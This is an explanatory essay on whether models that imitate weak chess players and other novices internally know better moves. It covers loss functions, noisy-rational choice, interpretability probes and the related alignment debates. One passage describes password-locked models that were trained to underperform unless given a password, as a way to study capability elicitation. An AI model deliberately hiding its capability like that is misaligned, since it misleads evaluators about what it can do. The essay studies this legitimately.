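# Do models trained to imitate weak demonstrators internally know stronger behavior?

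## What it means for an imitator to know more than it shows

An imitation model learns to predict what a person or another model, called its demonstrator, will do next, such as which chess move, word or label it will choose. Demonstrators are often weak. Developers train models on amateur chess games to get sparring partners that play like people, and they have language models act as learners at various levels so that teachers can try things out on them. In such cases, a correctly predicted mistake counts as a success. A model that predicts mistakes well may or may not also internally represent the better action that it does not output. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, give two reasons why this matters. A safety evaluator who judges a model by its outputs may underestimate what it could do under other conditions, and a simulated student that makes a novice's errors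 may not share the novice's ignorance.

Chess gives a small example. White moves the king's pawn two squares, Black does the same, and White brings the queen out to the edge of the board. In chess notation, which names squares by letter and number, this is 1.e4 e5 2.Qh5. The queen now attacks Black's undefended pawn on e5. Black's best reply is to defend it by moving a knight to c6. Many novices instead push a pawn to g6, which attacks the queen and looks energetic. White's queen then takes the pawn on e5 with check and also attacks the rook in the corner, along the diagonal that the push to g6 opened. Black has to answer the check and loses the rook. CoachJKane says in *Is Scholars Mate The Best Beginner Opening?* that more than 63 million beginners have done this on Chess.com. According to Lichess' *King's Pawn Game* page, White wins 79% of games after the pawn push and 48% after the knight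 move.

A model might predict that pawn push with very little computation, just by recognizing that a pawn can attack the enemy queen and that novices like attacking queens. Or it might work out White's winning reply and then adjust for how rarely a novice notices it. Both methods can produce the same prediction, so we can't tell from the prediction alone which one the model used.

### What the training rewards

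An imitation model outputs a probability for every available action. Training scores it by log loss, also called cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever the demonstrator actually did. With natural logarithms, an action that the model rated at 30% costs 1.2 when it happens, and one that it rated at 1% costs 4.6. If the demonstrator takes action *a* with probability *p(a)* and the model assigns it *q(a)*, the average loss is

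−Σ *p(a)* log *q(a)*.

The smallest value this loss can take is −Σ *p(a)* log *p(a)*, and the model's excess over that minimum is Σ *p(a)* log(*p(a)*/*q(a)*). By Gibbs' inequality, the excess is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on checking robots' actions, includes a short proof. The best imitation model therefore copies the demonstrator's distribution, including the bad moves.

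A chess player's Elo rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. Stronger players have higher ratings. Chessiverse's *Wayward Queen Attack* (2026) tabulates how players on the chess site Lichess answer the early queen. Around a rating of 400, 30.3% play the good knight move to c6, 24.6% move the other knight to f6, which leaves the e5 pawn undefended, and 13.9% push a pawn to g6. At 2500, 84.5% play the good knight move.

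If all the remaining replies are treated as one outcome, a model that exactly copies the move frequencies of the 400-rated players has an average loss of 1.34. If it instead shifts ten percentage points of probability from the losing pawn push to the good knight move, it predicts better chess, but its loss rises to 1.43. The formula doesn't measure the quality of a move, so representing the better action helps the model only to the extent that it improves the model's prediction of what the demonstrator will do. Most of the disagreement is about how often that happens.

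This optimum is an ideal, and approaching it takes enough data, a sufficiently expressive model and effective optimization (*I Predict Therefore I Am*, 2025). For several demonstrators, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show in *Transcendence* (2024) that if each is equally likely to supply any given example, the optimal model outputs the plain average of their distributions. In both cases, the mathematics determines what the model outputs but not how the model produces it.

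The model's play also depends on how a user draws moves from the forecast, which the temperature setting controls. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling, and near 0 the model always plays the most likely move. For the 400-rated players, the good knight move is 2.2 times as likely as the pawn push at temperature 1, 4.8 times at 0.5, and about 2,400 times at 0.1. At a temperature near 0, a perfect imitator of these novices would therefore answer the queen correctly every time without any hidden knowledge, because the good move was already their most common choice. But it would no longer be imitating them, because its moves wouldn't vary as theirs do. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) shows formally that a rule that always gives the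 same output has infinite log loss against any source that varies.

### Three training settings

Where a model's better knowledge could have come from depends on who taught it.

In weak-only training, the model sees only weak demonstrators. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built such a model, Maia 1100, as one of nine neural networks trained on Lichess games. There is one network for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games. Each network predicts the human's next move from the board and the last twelve half-moves, without searching through possible continuations. The average Lichess rating was 1525, so players in the 1100 band are below average, though they still play plenty of good moves. Maia 1100 predicts their exact move slightly more than half the time, and its correct predictions include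 mistakes as well as good moves. According to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*, the Maia models predict the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time even when a player leaves the queen to be taken for free, which would be impossible if such blunders were random.

Maia 1100 is not quite a pure imitator, since it was also trained to estimate who would win the game. That gives it some information about which positions are good, beyond what people played in them. ChessFormer 1000, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, also learned from weak players only. Its training data were written move lists from players rated up to 1000, and these too included the result of each game. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

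In mixed-skill training, one model learns from demonstrators of many skill levels. The skill level being predicted is often supplied as an input, which is called skill conditioning. Maia-2, the successor to the Maia networks, is a single network that takes the board and both players' ratings, grouped into eleven categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A user can keep the position fixed, lower the rating and get a novice's move.

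Strong-first training takes a model that is already capable and trains it to imitate weak behavior. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), for example, trained a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek coding model to reproduce the poor programs of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, unless the prompt contained a password, in which case it was to answer as well as it could. This is a fairly mild version of the setting, because the training data still included strong answers behind the password and so rewarded the model for keeping its skill. Fine-tuning on weak answers alone would make the skill harder to preserve. Prompting a capable model to act like a beginner is another version of the setting, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

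Finding knowledge of the better action would mean something different in each of the three kinds of system. In Maia 1100, that knowledge would have to come from weak players' games and their results. In Maia-2, it could have come entirely from the 2000-rated players' games. A password-locked model had the knowledge before the imitation training began, so the finding would show that the knowledge survived that training.

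### Ways of looking inside

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. In Maia-2, the list that feeds the final output layer has 1,024 entries. Researchers can read or change these numbers in several ways.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. Jiao and colleagues label each square of the board by whether the player to move has a piece there with more attackers than defenders. In the position with the early queen, the label for e5 is true because the queen attacks the pawn and nothing defends it. The label for f7 is false because the king defends the pawn that the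 queen attacks. A successful probe shows that the probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network relies on it.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a whole prediction from an intermediate layer by feeding that layer's activations straight into the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers. On the chess position, it might rank the knight move first halfway through the network and the pawn push first near the end. It can also produce nonsense if the middle layers store information in a form the output step cannot read.

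Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, to see whether the output changes. Finding a good direction is the hard part, and a sparse autoencoder can help. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that single features will correspond to things people can name, such as a threat to a particular piece. Jiao and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Maia-2. After finding features that track a threat, they can strengthen those features and write the result back into the network.

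### Four senses of "the model knows"

In the earlier example with the queen on h5, a model of one novice who nearly always pushes the pawn to g6 would give that move almost all of its probability. The model might still know the knight move in any of four senses.

The network may encode the relevant information, meaning that a probe can recover from the activations that the e5 pawn hangs, for example, or even that the knight move is best. But the forecast may not depend on that information. The network might track attacked pieces because doing so helps it predict moves in other positions, yet predict the pawn push here only because a pawn can reach the queen. Erasing the information about e5 would then leave the forecast unchanged.

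A model uses encoded information if altering that information changes its output, but this use need not produce better behavior. This novice may push the pawn mainly when something is under attack. In that case, strengthening the signal that the e5 pawn is threatened raises the probability the model assigns to the blunder, and weakening the signal lowers it. The model uses the threat to predict the mistake, but no small adjustment produces the knight move, because nothing in the network connects a threatened pawn with a piece that could guard it.

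Stronger behavior is recoverable if a model shows it after an intervention too small to have taught it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games are enough to take a chess network from random moves to superhuman play, so recovering the knight move after training on that scale would not be evidence of what the network contained beforehand. A single example is unlikely to have taught the behavior, and Greenblatt and colleagues found that one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of a locked model's performance on tasks with long written answers. Recoverable behavior may have no input that triggers it. Maia 1100, for example, has no input for raising its rating, but steering might bring out a defensive move that the network would otherwise never rank first in that position.

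In the last sense, a model knows the better action if it shows it under another input. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* a capability when it performs the task well on a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it when some reasonable prompt gets it to do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't hand over the answer, for example by including a French–English dictionary. In the chess case, a mixed-skill model might push the pawn at a low rating setting and play the knight move at a high one. A positive result is easy to recognize, but a negative one is never quite final because a prompt that nobody tried might have worked.

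This last sense does not imply the others. A network might work out the threat to e5 when set to a high rating but skip that computation when set to a low one. At the low rating, there would then be no knowledge of the better move to recover.

There are three views in the debate about what imitation models know. The first is that a model must represent the better action to predict mistakes well, because when and how people go wrong depends on what they overlooked. The second is that mistakes have their own regularities, which a model can learn without representing what the demonstrator should have done. The third is that imitators outperform their demonstrators only by averaging away errors that the demonstrators do not share, so a good move at low temperature is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

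## The case that predicting mistakes requires knowing the better move

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that text can be much harder to predict than to write. He is replying to the common argument that a language model can't become more capable than the people whose writing it learned to predict. One of his examples uses a hash function, which scrambles a text into a code that nobody can practically unscramble. Anyone can use the function to write a list of codes, each followed by the text it came from. A model that reads the list in order sees each code first, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement long after the model has matched the abilities of whoever wrote the list.

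Rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that the model acquires it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky with the example of a rock paper scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption. But a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random, so the difficulty of perfect play doesn't show that the program can do anything difficult.

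Yudkowsky applies his point to mistakes as well, writing that language models are "being trained to *predict* human error". He compares such a model to an actress who knows you well enough to guess which errors you will make and then plays you on stage. Guessing them correctly, he says, doesn't make her "just as error-prone as you". This is a fairly modest claim, because although the actress may be able to avoid the mistakes she performs, she could have learned your habits without knowing what you should have done.

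Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model can predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) well only if it understands the reality that produced it. People's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, he argued, so a good enough predictor could deduce those too. It could then guess what a person of much greater ability would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the model would get that insight, Sutskever answered, "From the data of regular people." In another interview that month, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world".

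Put together, these ideas give an argument about weak demonstrators that goes a little beyond what either man said:

1. Mistakes aren't random. Novices fall for some traps far more often than others.
2. A mistake becomes more likely as the right answer gets harder to see.
3. An accurate forecast therefore depends on what the right answer is, how hard it is to find, and how much this particular person tends to notice.
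4. A model that has learned all of this could keep the right answer, ignore the person's limits, and play better than the person does.

The argument that predicting an answer requires the knowledge behind it is hard to fault when the demonstrator is right. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the example of a student who asks a physics professor a new question. A model that can predict the professor's answer must be able to do the physics. But a novice who gives a wrong answer does so without working out the physics correctly, so perhaps a model can predict that answer without doing so either.

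### Evidence that mistakes follow difficulty

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) tests the link between mistakes and difficulty in chess endings. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces, so the result of perfect play from each one is known. The researchers counted a move as a blunder if it gave up a win or a draw that perfect play would have kept. They collected 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and measured the danger of each position by the share of its legal moves that were blunders.

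The test set was drawn from the most common positions, and half the moves in it were blunders, so guessing would score 50%. Predictions of whether a player would blunder were 73% accurate when based on the danger measure alone, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. A simple rule roughly fits the amateurs' error rates if each good move is taken to be 15 times as likely to be played as each blunder. For grandmasters the figure is about 100. When 80% of the legal moves are blunders, this rule gives amateurs a 21% chance of blundering and grandmasters a 4% chance. The amateurs' chance also falls to about 4% when only 40% of the moves are blunders.

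All this supports the argument, because counting the blunders in a position requires knowing which moves are right. In a version of the test with pairs of positions, Anderson and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the misplayed position 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the 720 people who took it as an online quiz. However, the classifier only had to predict whether a player would make a mistake. An imitation model must also predict which mistake, and the number of available blunders doesn't help with that.

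There is also some evidence that models learn about the player. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a language model trained only on game transcripts had learned to estimate the players' skill.

### Mistakes as noise

Researchers who infer people's goals from their choices often use a formula that captures the idea of a player who aims for the best move and sometimes misses. If *Q(a)* is the value of action *a* and β is the player's skill, the probability of choosing *a* is proportional to exp(β*Q(a)*):

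*P(a)* = exp(β*Q(a)*) / Σ exp(β*Q(b)*),

where the sum runs over every available action *b*. People call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero gives completely random choices, and an infinite β gives perfect ones. The formula also assumes very little. Suppose you know only that a person's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the most random distribution consistent with that fact has exactly this form, and that a bigger shortfall means a smaller β.

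In a position with two moves, where the good one is worth 2 more than the other, the probability of playing the good move is 1/(1 + exp(−2β)). A novice with a β of 0.2 plays it with probability 0.60, and an expert with a β of 2 plays it with probability 0.98. A model that computes the values of the moves and the novice's β could therefore play like the expert by raising β from 0.2 to 2.

The model wouldn't have to work out β and the difference in value separately. The forecast depends only on their product, so the novice's choices here fit a β of 2 and a difference of 0.2 just as well. To play better, the model only needs to multiply that product by ten, which is what sampling at a temperature of 0.1 does. If novices really were noisily rational, a perfect imitation model's knowledge of the better move would be easy to access, because anyone could get expert play from the model by turning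 down the temperature.

The formula also implies that, with correct values and a positive β, the best move is always the most likely one, however weak the player. The 400-rated players on Lichess fit this as a group, since the good knight move is their most common reply to the early queen. But a novice who nearly always pushes the pawn to g6 doesn't fit, and that is the kind of player for whom hidden knowledge would be interesting.

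### When the novice misjudges the position

If the novice instead thinks the bad move is better by 1, the probability of the good move is 1/(1 + exp(β)), which is 0.45 when β is 0.2 and 0.12 when β is 2. β measures how consistently the player acts on their own judgment, so when that judgment is wrong, a higher β makes the mistake more common. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, so it makes this novice play worse, even though it improved the noisy novice's play.

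Something like this may happen in real games. Anderson and colleagues found that in several of the most common endings in their data, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they give, the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so there was no long-term reason to give up the win. They don't explain the pattern, but it would arise if players shared a misconception and stronger players followed it more reliably.

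Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made a related objection in reply to Yudkowsky. He divided errors into random and systematic ones. Predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often "to emulate the process which led to the error". In the chess example, a model that copied the novice's quick glance at the queen would never have to consider White's reply.

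The argument for hidden knowledge is stronger when the novice sometimes sees the danger. A player might spot White's reply to the pawn push in three games out of ten and defend the pawn in those games. Knowing which tempting moves have a refutation, and how easy the refutation is to see, helps predict such a player across many positions. Whether this knowledge is worth learning depends on how much it lowers the loss. It doesn't improve predictions of a player who never spots refutations.

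Christiano raised a more general version of the problem, asking whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. One could test this by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. A model that copies a novice's reasoning will also copy its faults. Christiano agrees that a near-perfect predictor would be smart in its own right, but he expects AI to transform the world well before prediction gets that good, so he still considers the question empirical.

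The same problem affects Sutskever's idea of extrapolating from ordinary people to a wiser one. A model that extends the trend from a hesitant novice to a more consistent one goes from 0.45 to 0.12. It would have to extrapolate towards better judgment instead, but this novice's moves don't show which direction that is. Sutskever has also become less confident about generalization. In late 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

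### Why behavior can't separate values from biases

Suppose a novice answers the early queen with the knight move 45% of the time and the pawn push 55% of the time. At least three explanations fit these numbers exactly, so a model may not be able to tell from the games alone that the novice is confused.

| Explanation | β | Knight move's lead, as the novice judges it | Knight move's true lead | Move to play |
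|---|---|---|---|---|
| The novice judges correctly, and the pawn push really is better | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | Pawn push |
| The novice overrates the pawn push | 0.2 | −1 | +2 | Knight move |
| The novice judges correctly but leans towards worse moves | −0.1 | +2 | +2 | Knight move |

In each case, β times the judged lead is −0.2, so the forecasts and the training loss are identical. The calculation in the second row doesn't use the true lead, so the forecast would be the same whether that lead were 2 or 200.

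Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, combined with a planner, which turns wants into behavior and contains all the person's biases. They assume an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more watching can't help. A perfect imitation model would be in the same position. Even with this information, every possible reward function fits the behavior, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and always produces that behavior.

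A machine that acts on the inferred goals could therefore do badly. For any policy it follows, there is a reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible for any policy and reward function. The person's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function, including that one.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out a planner that ignores what the person wants. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates its planner and reward function. A novice who always pushes the pawn might want nothing and push it out of habit, might want precisely to push the pawn and do it perfectly, or might hate pushing the pawn and always choose the move they hate most. These explanations are all absurd, but each is about as short as an explanation can be, because a program can build it from the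 behavior with a few extra steps.

Reversing a sensible explanation also makes it only slightly more complex. We can explain a novice's moves by saying that the novice wants to win but plays imperfectly, and it is almost as simple to say that the novice wants to lose but keeps choosing moves that suit a player who wants to win.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include details like that. This part of their argument is informal, and it assumes that nobody chose the programming language to make the sensible explanation short.

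The habit-driven novice corresponds to an imitation model that has learned only the mistakes. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model represents the better move. But the theorem doesn't show that the model fails to represent it, because neural network training doesn't search for the shortest program, and a network may learn from other players or other data which moves win.

### What breaks the tie

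Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People share many of these, so they can often agree that somebody made a mistake. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but under it, a consistent mistake counts as a preference.

Other assumptions allow for consistent mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulated people who are too optimistic, who give losses too much weight, or who care only about the immediate reward. These biases change how a person evaluates actions, whereas the noisy-rational model adds randomness to the choice. An observer who assumed our novice was short-sighted could explain the pawn push by its immediate attack on the queen, without concluding it was a good move.

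Developers can infer a reward function from people's comparisons of pairs of a language model's answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes keeping the noisy-rational formula for this but letting β vary, with a lower β giving less weight to comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias. This could work well if someone can tell which comparisons those are, but that judgment is again an assumption about how people go wrong.

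Chess has an advantage here, because we know what the players are supposed to want and the games have results. On Lichess, Black avoids losing 21% of games after the pawn push and 52% after the knight move. Suppose the novice from the table gets the same results. If we look only at the games that Black didn't lose, the knight move's share is

(0.45 × 0.52) / (0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.21) = 0.67.

The move was less common than the pawn push overall, but more common among the games that went well. Some of the gap in the Lichess figures probably exists because weaker players choose the pawn push more often, so the move's true effect may be smaller.

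In reply to Yudkowsky, a commenter called titotal argued that a model trained on human chess games would only learn to play human chess. Tom Shlomi answered that if the transcripts name the winner before listing the moves, a user can ask for a game that White wins and get better play than the average in the data. This method needs no assumption about the players' biases, but the model can only learn about moves that somebody tried in the same position or a similar one.

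Watching a player improve can also help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees a learner's actions but not the rewards. In one version, the learner is noisily rational and starts with mistaken values, which approach the true ones fast enough that the average error goes to zero. For example, a learner with a β of 2 who at first values the bad move 1 higher than the good move plays the good move 12% of the time. Once the learner correctly values the good move 2 higher, that rises to 98%. In a long enough record, the later choices outweigh the early ones, so an observer who knows β can recover the true values from how often the learner chose each action, apart from a constant added to all of them.

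In another version, the learner's average loss from not playing the best action shrinks to zero, but its mistakes needn't follow any particular pattern. The observer can do almost as well as the learner by copying the learner's latest action. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much better the best action is than the others. Noise in the learner's choices helps the observer, because a learner that never chooses an inferior action gives no information about which inferior actions are worse.

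Both versions assume that the learner is getting closer to the truth. Players who have stopped improving may keep a misconception for good. In the endings where stronger players blundered more often, an observer who inferred the better move from how play changes with skill would learn the wrong move. Methods that learn values from demonstrations ranked from worse to better rely on a similar assumption about the ranking.

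## The case that a predictor can learn the mistakes alone

A model can imitate the novice who overrates the pawn push without working out how good the knight move is. More generally, on the second view, working out the best move lowers the loss only if the demonstrator's behavior depends on what that move is. If weak players do the same thing whether or not a better move exists, training doesn't push the model to find it.

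### When knowing the better move helps

Let *A* be the demonstrator's action, *B* the better move, and *C* everything cheaper that the model already tracks, such as which pieces can capture which. A forecast based on *C* alone can reach an average loss of *H(A | C)*, the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know *C*. With *B* as well, it can reach *H(A | B, C)*. Knowing the better move can therefore save at most

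*I(A; B | C)* = *H(A | C)* − *H(A | B, C)*.

This is the mutual information between the better move and the action, given *C*. It is zero exactly when, among positions with the same *C*, knowing the better move doesn't help predict the demonstrator's action. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that half of all positions contain a tactic, a short sequence of moves that wins material. In the other half, one move looks like the start of a tactic but doesn't work. Weak players choose the move 30% of the time when it works and 10% when it doesn't. A model that can't tell the two kinds of position apart does best by always forecasting 20%, for an average loss of 0.500 nats on whether the player will choose the move. A model that can tell them apart forecasts 30% or 10%, and its average loss is 0.468 nats, about 0.032 lower.

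If the players instead choose the move 30% of the time with the tactic and 28% without it, the saving is about 0.00024 nats, over a hundred times less. For small gaps, the saving grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a gap one-tenth the size gives about a hundredth of the saving. Detecting the tactic would help the model just as much if players chose the key move *less* often when it worked.

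Even when the gap is large, learning the tactic may not improve a model's predictions if a simpler cue explains the gap. Suppose weak players don't notice the tactic but like giving check. They choose the move 30% of the time when it gives check and 5% when it doesn't. If the key move gives check in every position with the tactic, and the similar-looking move gives check in a fifth of the positions without it, the players again choose the move 30% of the time with the tactic and 10% without it. A model that detects checks lowers its loss by 0.054 nats, and learning about the tactic afterwards lowers it no further.

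The moves of real weak players carry some information about the better move. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The stronger versions were better at predicting human moves at almost every skill level, even though they played far better than those humans. The Maia networks predicted the moves much more accurately than Stockfish did. The quantity in the formula is how much Stockfish's choice would add to what a Maia network already tracks, and this comparison doesn't measure it.

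*C* also has to be limited to what the model can work out with little computation. A chess position determines its own best move, so someone with unlimited time to analyze it would learn nothing from being told that move. If *C* were the whole position, the formula would give zero for every player, including one who always finds the best move.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information in a way that allows for this, counting only what a given family of predictors can use. In classical information theory, an opponent's encrypted messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even for someone who can't decrypt them. With no limits on the family of predictors, the paper's measure becomes ordinary mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional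 version, which measures how much usable information one variable adds beyond what another provides. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, a feature computed from the input can't create information, but it can make existing information easier to use. The better move would be a feature of this kind, and one that takes a lot of computation to find.

The argument applies most directly to weak-only training. In mixed-skill training, the stronger players' moves depend much more on whether the tactic works, so detecting it improves predictions more. In strong-first training, the model could already detect the tactic, and the formula can be used only to work out whether imitation rewards the model for continuing to detect it.

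### Why small savings may go unlearned

Training favors detecting the tactic whenever the saving is above zero, but the saving may be too small for the model to learn to do so. One limit is the amount of data. Over 100 positions from the first example, a model that detects the tactic gains about 3.2 nats in total, making the players' actual moves about 26 times as likely. The same gain takes about 13,000 positions in the 30% against 28% case. Each Maia network learned from 12 million games, so even the smaller effect would show up in its data if the tactic were common. But particular tactics are usually rare. If the tactic appears in one position in a hundred, detecting it in the 30% against 10% case gains only about 0.0015 nats per prediction on average.

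The other limit is the network's capacity, since learning to detect the tactic competes with every other way to reduce the loss. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn skills in discrete chunks, starting with those they use most often. Larger models and longer training would then add rarer skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) gives a reason for this order under plain gradient descent, the basic method of training networks. On this account, a rarer skill gets a proportionally weaker training signal and takes proportionally longer to learn, so one that comes up a hundredth as often takes a hundred times as long. A skill that helps only slightly each time is probably slow to learn as well.

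Networks can also rely more on an easy cue than on a more accurate one. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks to predict a yes-or-no label from 32 binary inputs. Sixteen of the inputs encoded an easy feature, which a single layer could extract, and the other sixteen encoded a hard one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, the networks relied more on the easy one. The best possible predictions from the easy feature alone would have had a loss of 0.50 nats, compared with 0.33 from the hard feature alone. That gap of about 0.18 nats is more than five times the reduction in loss in the first chess example. However, the networks were trained on only 256 examples, and with more they might have learned the hard feature.

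Hermann and Lampinen then trained classifiers to read each feature from the networks' last hidden layer. The classifiers could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear ones. If chess tactics are like the hard feature, a network that predicts novices' moves from easier cues may not contain the tactics in any readable form.

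Models may also drop distinctions that make no difference to the next prediction. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models on transcripts of the board game Othello, where two different boards can allow the same set of legal moves. They then fine-tuned a model to output the board itself. When it got the board wrong, the board it output often still allowed exactly the right legal moves. They also gave several types of model small new tasks based on the board, and all of them treated different boards more alike when those boards had the same legal moves. For a model trained on novices, a position with a tactic and one without it would be a similar pair if the novices played the same way in both. However, these tests measure what a model learns easily from new examples, so the activations could still contain some information about the full board.

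### Sutton and Hubinger

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, holds a broad version of this view about language models. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that copying people's words doesn't give a system a model of the world. People have such a model, he argued, but language models mimic people, so they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said that nothing in a language model's training defines the right thing to say, so there is no truth for its knowledge to be about. In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding the results of their actions, the right action is the one that earns reward.

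Patel objected that emulating trillions of words of text would seem to require a world model, and that a model predicting the next token is already predicting what comes next. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. This distinction is harder to draw in a chess transcript, where every other move is the opponent's response. A model trained on such a transcript has to predict the novice's pawn push and then White's capture, so the data include what happens after a mistake.

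Patel also pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, and that those systems had in some way been given the goal of finding a proof. Finding a chess tactic also involves working out consequences, so he might accept that a network could learn to do it. But a model that imitates novices has no goal of finding tactics. Sutton wasn't talking about weak demonstrators in particular, and he doesn't dismiss language models entirely. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts them at roughly a quarter of intelligence.

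*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) shares some of these premises. Hubinger and colleagues see no reason why a model trained purely to imitate people would become more capable than those people. They also expect a language model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant places, because extra detail brings diminishing returns in predicting text. They worry that the loss rewards predicting "fiddly details", such as which synonym a writer picks, and that these could take up capacity needed for harder problems.

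However, they don't think a model could simulate a writer without simulating the world, since what people write depends on what is around them. They expect that once fine details stop yielding gains, a model would use added capacity for larger-scale matters. They say something similar about situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own place in the world. It barely helps with predicting text, so a model may go a long time without it, but eventually it becomes the most efficient improvement left. On their account, a small benefit delays learning but doesn't rule it out. This fits the formula, in which a large enough model has a reason to learn something unless the saving is exactly zero.

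Hubinger and colleagues also allow that a model might be superhuman at a task, yet you couldn't get it to perform at that level by asking it to predict people if nobody it might be predicting could plausibly do so. They therefore only partly support the view that predictors learn only the mistakes.

### Features that pay elsewhere

The calculation so far assumes that each piece of knowledge has only one use. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) loosely defines skills as reusable abilities that contribute to predictions across many examples. A network may therefore keep a feature that is almost useless for one kind of prediction because it helps with another.

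This could easily happen in the position with the early queen. Suppose that detecting an undefended pawn under attack lowers the model's loss by only 0.00024 nats when it predicts Black's moves, because these novices rarely react to the threat. White's players do like taking free pawns, so the same feature lowers the loss by 0.032 nats on their moves. If half the predictions are for each side, the average reduction is about 0.016 nats, 67 times the reduction for Black's moves alone. Maia 1100 also learned to estimate who would win, which is another reason it would keep such features.

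Shared features can also reduce the training needed to find the better move. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the idea of learning in discrete chunks because it typically treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work suggesting that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A network that already tracks attacks and defenses for other reasons might need only a little more training to find a defensive move.

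Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about a different worry, that a model might come to believe its training data come from a simulation. Considering this possibility doesn't improve training performance, so one could hope the model won't devote capacity to it, unless it has learned a very general search over explanations for its data, which will include this one anyway. In the same way, a chess network that learned a general method for looking ahead would find refutations that novices never see.

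Whether networks learn such general methods is uncertain. Vafa and colleagues trained another model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The law of gravitation explains every orbit, so it would have been a useful shared feature. But when they fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational forces, its predictions fit a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The model seems to have used separate shortcuts instead of the general law.

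The shared computation may also not include finding the better move. A network can track the attack on the e5 pawn in order to predict White's capture without working out that Black should bring out the knight. It would then have only some of the information it needs to find the right answer.

### What would separate the two views

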